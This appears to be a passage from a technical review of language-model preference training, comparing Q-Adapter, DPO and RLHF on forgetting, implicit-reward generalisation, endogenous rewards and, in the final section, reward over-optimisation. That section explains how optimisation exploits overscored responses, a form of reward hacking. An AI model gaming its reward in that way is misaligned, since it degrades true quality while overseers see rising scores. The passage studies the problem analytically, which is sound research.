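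Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the reward model picked the preferred response on held-out pairs, which would help distinguish a bad reward model from a bad PPO run. They also don't report PPO's learning rate or KL weight. If the reward model ranked 75% of pairs correctly, the fault probably lay in the optimisation, but if it ranked only 55% correctly, no optimiser could have done well with it.

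The researchers also tuned Q-Adapter more than DPO. They compared several values of α₀ and of the L2 weight η for Q-Adapter, but used the default settings of TRL, an open-source training library, for DPO. The default β is 0.1, and a larger β would keep the model closer to the base and should reduce forgetting. If they also used the default batch size of 8 examples per graphics card, DPO made many more and noisier updates than Q-Adapter, whose batches held 512 pairs. Such differences can affect forgetting independently of the loss function.

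A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs and vary the setting that controls its distance from the base model (α₀ for Q-Adapter, β for DPO and the KL weight for PPO). Plotting retained ability against win rate would give a curve for each method. Each method currently has only one point, so a better point for Q-Adapter doesn't rule out that DPO might match or beat it at another value of β.

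### What might explain the retention

In theory, keeping r₁ in the objective gives Q-Adapter no advantage over a KL penalty with matching weights. The frozen base model, which is still used during generation, could explain the retention by itself. If its log-probabilities dominate the sum, the customised model stays close to the base however the adapter was trained.

This is more plausible for the preprint than for the published version. In the preprint, the program adds the adapter's output and the frozen model's log-probabilities with equal weight. If the adapter barely favours any answer to a maths problem, the frozen model can determine the answer, which would fit the preprint's result that Q-Adapter kept or even improved most of the base model's scores on DSP. In the published version, the frozen model's term is too weak to preserve those abilities, so the retention there probably comes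 from the training, perhaps from the L2 penalty, the large batches or the division of each preference gap by the text's length.

The simplest ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed) would set α₀ to zero, retrain the adapter and run it alone, and keep everything else the same. If the GSM8K score stays near 78%, the frozen model isn't responsible for it at the published settings. A developer could then merge the adapter into the base model and avoid the second pass for every token.

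DPO could be tested in a similar way by averaging the logits of a DPO model with those of its base model at each token, which halves the change that DPO made to them. This should reduce forgetting but also weaken the new preference. If the averaged model matched Q-Adapter on both retained abilities and win rate, keeping a frozen model would be enough, and the Q-function would add no benefit measurable on these benchmarks. If it kept its abilities but had a lower win rate, Q-Adapter's advantage would come from the way it learns. Another DPO run with an L2 penalty and Q-Adapter's batch size would test the explanations based on training differences.

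### Replications

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun Q-Adapter, even as a baseline. Wang and colleagues cite its results but didn't rerun it. All the evidence on Q-Adapter therefore comes from two sets of experiments by the group that invented it, and the settings differ too much for one set to confirm the other in detail.

*BAPO* would be a natural baseline to add if the experiments were rerun. It appeared in the same month as the first Q-Adapter preprint, addresses the same kind of forgetting and trains on the same four domains, but the later version of Q-Adapter doesn't compare against it. *BAPO* also separates the loss of general knowledge from the loss of general alignment with human preferences. Q-Adapter's DSP tests cover mainly knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. A model could keep its MMLU score and still become less willing to refuse a dangerous request,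 which would be the more serious loss for a base model whose r₁ is supposed to represent human values.

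## Whether implicit rewards judge new responses as well as a reward model

No published test seems to show how well Q-Adapter's implicit reward ranks responses outside its training data. Several papers have tested DPO's implicit reward this way, and a scalar reward model fitted to the same comparisons usually did better on unfamiliar responses. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO, their first results suggested that DPO and PPO policies generalise about equally well, but they asked for a fuller study.

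Although DPO and RLHF share an optimum, an implicit reward may not score new responses as accurately as a reward model does. A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so many scoring functions fit it equally well. Which one training finds depends on how the network computes the score.

A scalar reward model maps the finished response to an internal representation h(x, y), a vector of a few thousand numbers. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, u · h(x, y), with learned weights u. An implicit reward has to produce the same score from next-token quantities. In Q-Adapter these include V̂ at every position, which depends on every token in the vocabulary, although the training data usually contains a continuation for only one of them.

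### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same comparisons, starting from three fine-tuned open models. They trained separately on conversations from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two models' answers), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the three training sets.

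| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, scalar | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

Implicit rewards and scalar reward models performed about equally well on the dataset they were trained on, where the scalar model scored higher in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the scalar model scored higher in more than 90% of the experiments, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Both averaged at least 10 points lower there than on the training dataset, so the change of data affected scores more than the choice between them.

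The other datasets differ from the training data in both their prompts and their responses. Lin and colleagues tested these differences separately with Gemma 2B, using new responses to familiar kinds of prompt in one test and news articles to summarise instead of Reddit posts in the other. The scalar model did better in both.

There were exceptions. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, the implicit reward scored higher than the scalar model when both were trained on Arena (60.1% versus 56.3%), but lower when both were trained on UltraFeedback (63.8% versus 69.4%).

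A difference of a few points in accuracy can affect the model trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write eight answers to each new prompt, and trained it again on the best and worst answers, as ranked by either a scalar reward model or the implicit reward. After two of these extra rounds, the model trained with the scalar reward had a length-corrected win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The model trained with the implicit reward reached 11.1%, only a point higher than before the extra rounds. The experiment used one small model, but the result agrees with the accuracy tests.

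### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the particular words in the training responses. Their argument is easiest to follow when every response is a single token.

Suppose the prompt asks whether the model agrees with some statement. The training data prefers "Yes" to "No", and the test pair is "Sure" and "Nope". DPO's loss depends on log π("Yes") − log π("No"). The softmax has the same denominator for both probabilities, so this difference depends only on the logits of the two words. The output layer has a separate list of weights for each token. If training changes only that layer, it changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No", so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stay equal however long training lasts.

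A scalar reward model has no separate weights for each word, so if it represents a response ending in "Sure" similarly to one ending in "Yes", raising the score of the "Yes" response also raises the score of the "Sure" response.

Razin and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. They assume that the internal representations stay fixed, that every training response is one token long, that both kinds of model can fit the training data perfectly, and that none of the test tokens occurred in training. Under these conditions, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on new tokens. The scalar model can do much better, but only if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

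In longer responses, the effect can be worse than a tie. Suppose the base model gives "agree" and "concur" 50% each after "Yes, I", and "disagree" and "object" 50% each after "No, I". Training on "Yes, I agree" over "No, I disagree" might raise "agree" to 80% and lower "disagree" to 20%, which leaves "concur" at 20% and "object" at 80%. At β = 1, the last word then contributes log(0.2/0.5) − log(0.8/0.5) = −1.39 to the gap between "Yes, I concur" and "No, I object", which favors the wrong response. The opening words still favor the right one, but a paraphrase that also replaced them would remove that contribution.

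Razin and colleagues observed such a reversal. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were about 2% accurate, far below chance. All the weights could change during training, so the reversal doesn't depend on fixed representations.

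They then ran experiments on ordinary preference data, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs of each. GPT-4.1 reworded the responses in the UltraFeedback test set or translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
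| Chat (UltraFeedback) | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row fits the explanation best. The implicit reward learned one set of maths problems almost perfectly, but its accuracy was close to chance on another set, where the scalar model made almost no ranking errors.

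The third row shows a 10-point difference in the opposite direction, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This result may not be general. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the scalar model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also consists of maths and code, and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10. Lin and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods on that dataset, which may have helped the implicit reward.

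Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap and found that neither accounted for it. The first was that a scalar model uses only the final representation, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished text. Scalar models still did better when trained on the representations at every token. The second was that an implicit reward subtracts the base model's log-probability, but removing that term did not eliminate the gap.

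That last control matters for Q-Adapter because the base model's term almost vanishes at Q-Adapter's published settings. The closest tested method is therefore the implicit reward without a reference model, rather than standard DPO.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

Another explanation starts from the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why fitting a reward model first often gives better language models than DPO, even though the extra step can't add information about what people prefer.

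The two routes provably have the same optima if the reward network and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and the optimisation is exact. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the solution. This holds for any amount of data.

To see where practice departs from this, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways, both using DPO as the optimiser. The first ran DPO directly on the human comparisons. The second fitted a scalar reward model to the same comparisons, used it to score 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The number of updates and all other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained using a reward model had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher, and this lead held as they varied the amount of human data.

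They also compared three rewards on held-out pairs. The scalar reward model did best, followed by a policy's log-probability without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward behind people's choices is simpler than the policy that maximises it, and that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. On their account, fitting a reward model finds a simple reward, which limits the later optimisation to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

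If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, so they constructed two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them took almost no planning. In the other, the preferences came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge that computes ROUGE-L must in effect know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward model improved results by at most about 1 point in the two-word case and not at all with ROUGE-L. A scalar model much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging is simpler than writing.

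These results support the hypothesis but don't rule out another explanation. Two-word summaries can't differ from each other as much as longer ones, which could shrink any method's lead. The experiments also cover only summarisation.

Razin and colleagues dispute part of the explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the probability of a right answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). For example, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5, a model that initially solves a problem once in a million attempts can reach that margin while still solving it at most 7.4 times in a million.

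One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every graph. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. It generated no valid routes, but its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for a scalar reward model. A model can do this by lowering the probability of any step between unconnected points, which identifies invalid routes without showing how to finish a valid one.

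A model's implicit reward can therefore identify good answers before the model has learned to write them. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately than reward models. Razin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the difficulty of writing good answers may still explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF.

Swamy and colleagues extend their argument to Q-functions. They reason that learning a soft Q-function from comparisons should be as hard as learning the policy, because converting between the two is easy, while getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. They didn't train a separate Q-function to test this.

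The same conversion works for Q̂ once the base model is known, so the argument applies to residual Q-functions too. The residual could be simpler than the full Q-function, since the base model already supplies most of what a fluent answer needs, but it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Suppose people prefer stories whose last line repeats the first. A reward model only has to compare two lines, while the Q̂ of a word in the middle of the story depends on how likely the base model is to end the story with its first line from that point.

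*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Q-RM, which learns Q-values for tokens in a separate network from the one that generates text. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities. If Swamy and colleagues are right, however, using a separate network doesn't make the Q-values easier to learn.

### Rewards read out of an ordinary language model

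Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a much more favourable case for implicit rewards. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call the endogenous reward, and that developers can extract it without any preference comparisons.

They treat the model's logits as a soft Q-function and apply the inverse Bellman step, just as Q-Adapter does, but without a base model to subtract. With α as the entropy weight, the reward for a token is

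r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The values cancel as they do for DPO, so the endogenous reward ranks responses to a prompt by their total probability under the model.

Li, Xu and colleagues justify treating probable text as good text by assuming that the training text comes from an expert whose behaviour is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by α. If the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the expert's, the preference probabilities it implies are off by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response. At α = 1 and H = 200, this bound reaches 1 when ε is 0.01, and it then guarantees nothing, because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. No real model is likely to match its source that closely on every token, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

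The method, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons about chat, maths, code and safety. The best trained scalar reward model in the comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model, got 70.1%, and a 13-billion-parameter DPO model got 63.8%. Three ways of prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge got between 44.2% and 64.6%.

This is a surprisingly good result for a method with no training of its own, but the endogenous reward only ties with Skywork-Reward, and the tie depends on chat, where it got 84.7% and Skywork-Reward got 69.5%. Skywork-Reward was ahead by 1 to 5 points on maths, code and safety. The endogenous reward's average is also uncertain, because it is 71.5% across the four subjects but 70.2% across the three difficulty levels, while the two averages agree for the trained models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also not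 a pure next-token predictor, since its developers had already trained it on preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues call the results initial.

The method can also follow instructions. On the Domain-Specific Preference data that Li, Zhang and colleagues used for Q-Adapter, it ranked between 63% and 77% of pairs correctly with only a prompt describing the wanted domain. With the prompt for another domain, accuracy fell as low as 30%. So a capable model already has some of the preferences that Q-Adapter learns in those experiments.

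If Q-Adapter's network starts as a copy of the base model's logits, its implied reward before training is almost exactly the base model's endogenous reward at the published settings, whereas DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response. In the single-token example, with only the output layer changing, DPO would leave "Sure" and "Nope" tied, while Q-Adapter would keep ranking them by the base model's logits. This ranking could help Q-Adapter judge unfamiliar wording when the base model's probabilities agree with the new preference and hurt when they don't, but nobody has tested which happens more often.

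Optimising an endogenous reward is riskier than ranking with it. The policy that maximises it always writes the model's most probable response. But Li, Xu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They didn't train the same model with a scalar reward for comparison. They show that repeating the process gives no further gain, and warn that it could amplify the model's existing biases.

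For open-ended writing, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related failure, which it calls triviality bias. Its remedy compares a specialist model with a generalist one and applies a correction that depends on the token's probability. This replaces a single model's log-probabilities with a comparison between two models, as in DPO's implicit reward.

### Over-optimisation

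Any learned reward contains errors, and optimisation favours responses on which the errors are large and positive. Suppose nearly all responses have a true quality of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but one in a thousand has a true quality of 0 and the reward model gives it 6. The best KL-penalised policy produces the bad response 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.5. Lowering β therefore raises the measured score while the average true quality falls from 0.87 to 0.04, which is called over-optimisation.

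Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against those models and recorded the gold score. The gold score followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. In both cases, the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model, so the damage is partly predictable.

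The problem remains without a separate reward model, because the calculation with β depends only on the wrong score, whether a separate network produces it or a Q-function implies it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at several levels of KL divergence.

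In RLHF, a developer might notice over-optimisation when the reward model's scores rise while separately measured human ratings fall. The developer can then retrain the reward model on the responses it scored too highly. In DPO and Q-Adapter, the same weights determine both the reward and the policy, so checking for over-optimisation requires an outside judge.

Over-optimisation can also happen without further training. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step, extends them all, and returns a highly probable complete one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that searching for probable text under a DPO model is equivalent to searching with a reward function. A simple beam search improved on the DPO model's ordinary output, but wider beams reportedly made the answers longer and lowered their win rates. A more thorough search should help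 if the implicit reward is accurate, so such a decline would suggest that the search had reached responses that the implicit reward scores too highly.

A developer could run a similar experiment on Q-Adapter without retraining, by multiplying Q̂ by increasingly large factors during generation and asking people to rate the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Their L2 penalty limits the implied rewards of responses in the training data, which may slow over-optimisation, but it doesn't directly limit the rewards of responses outside that data.
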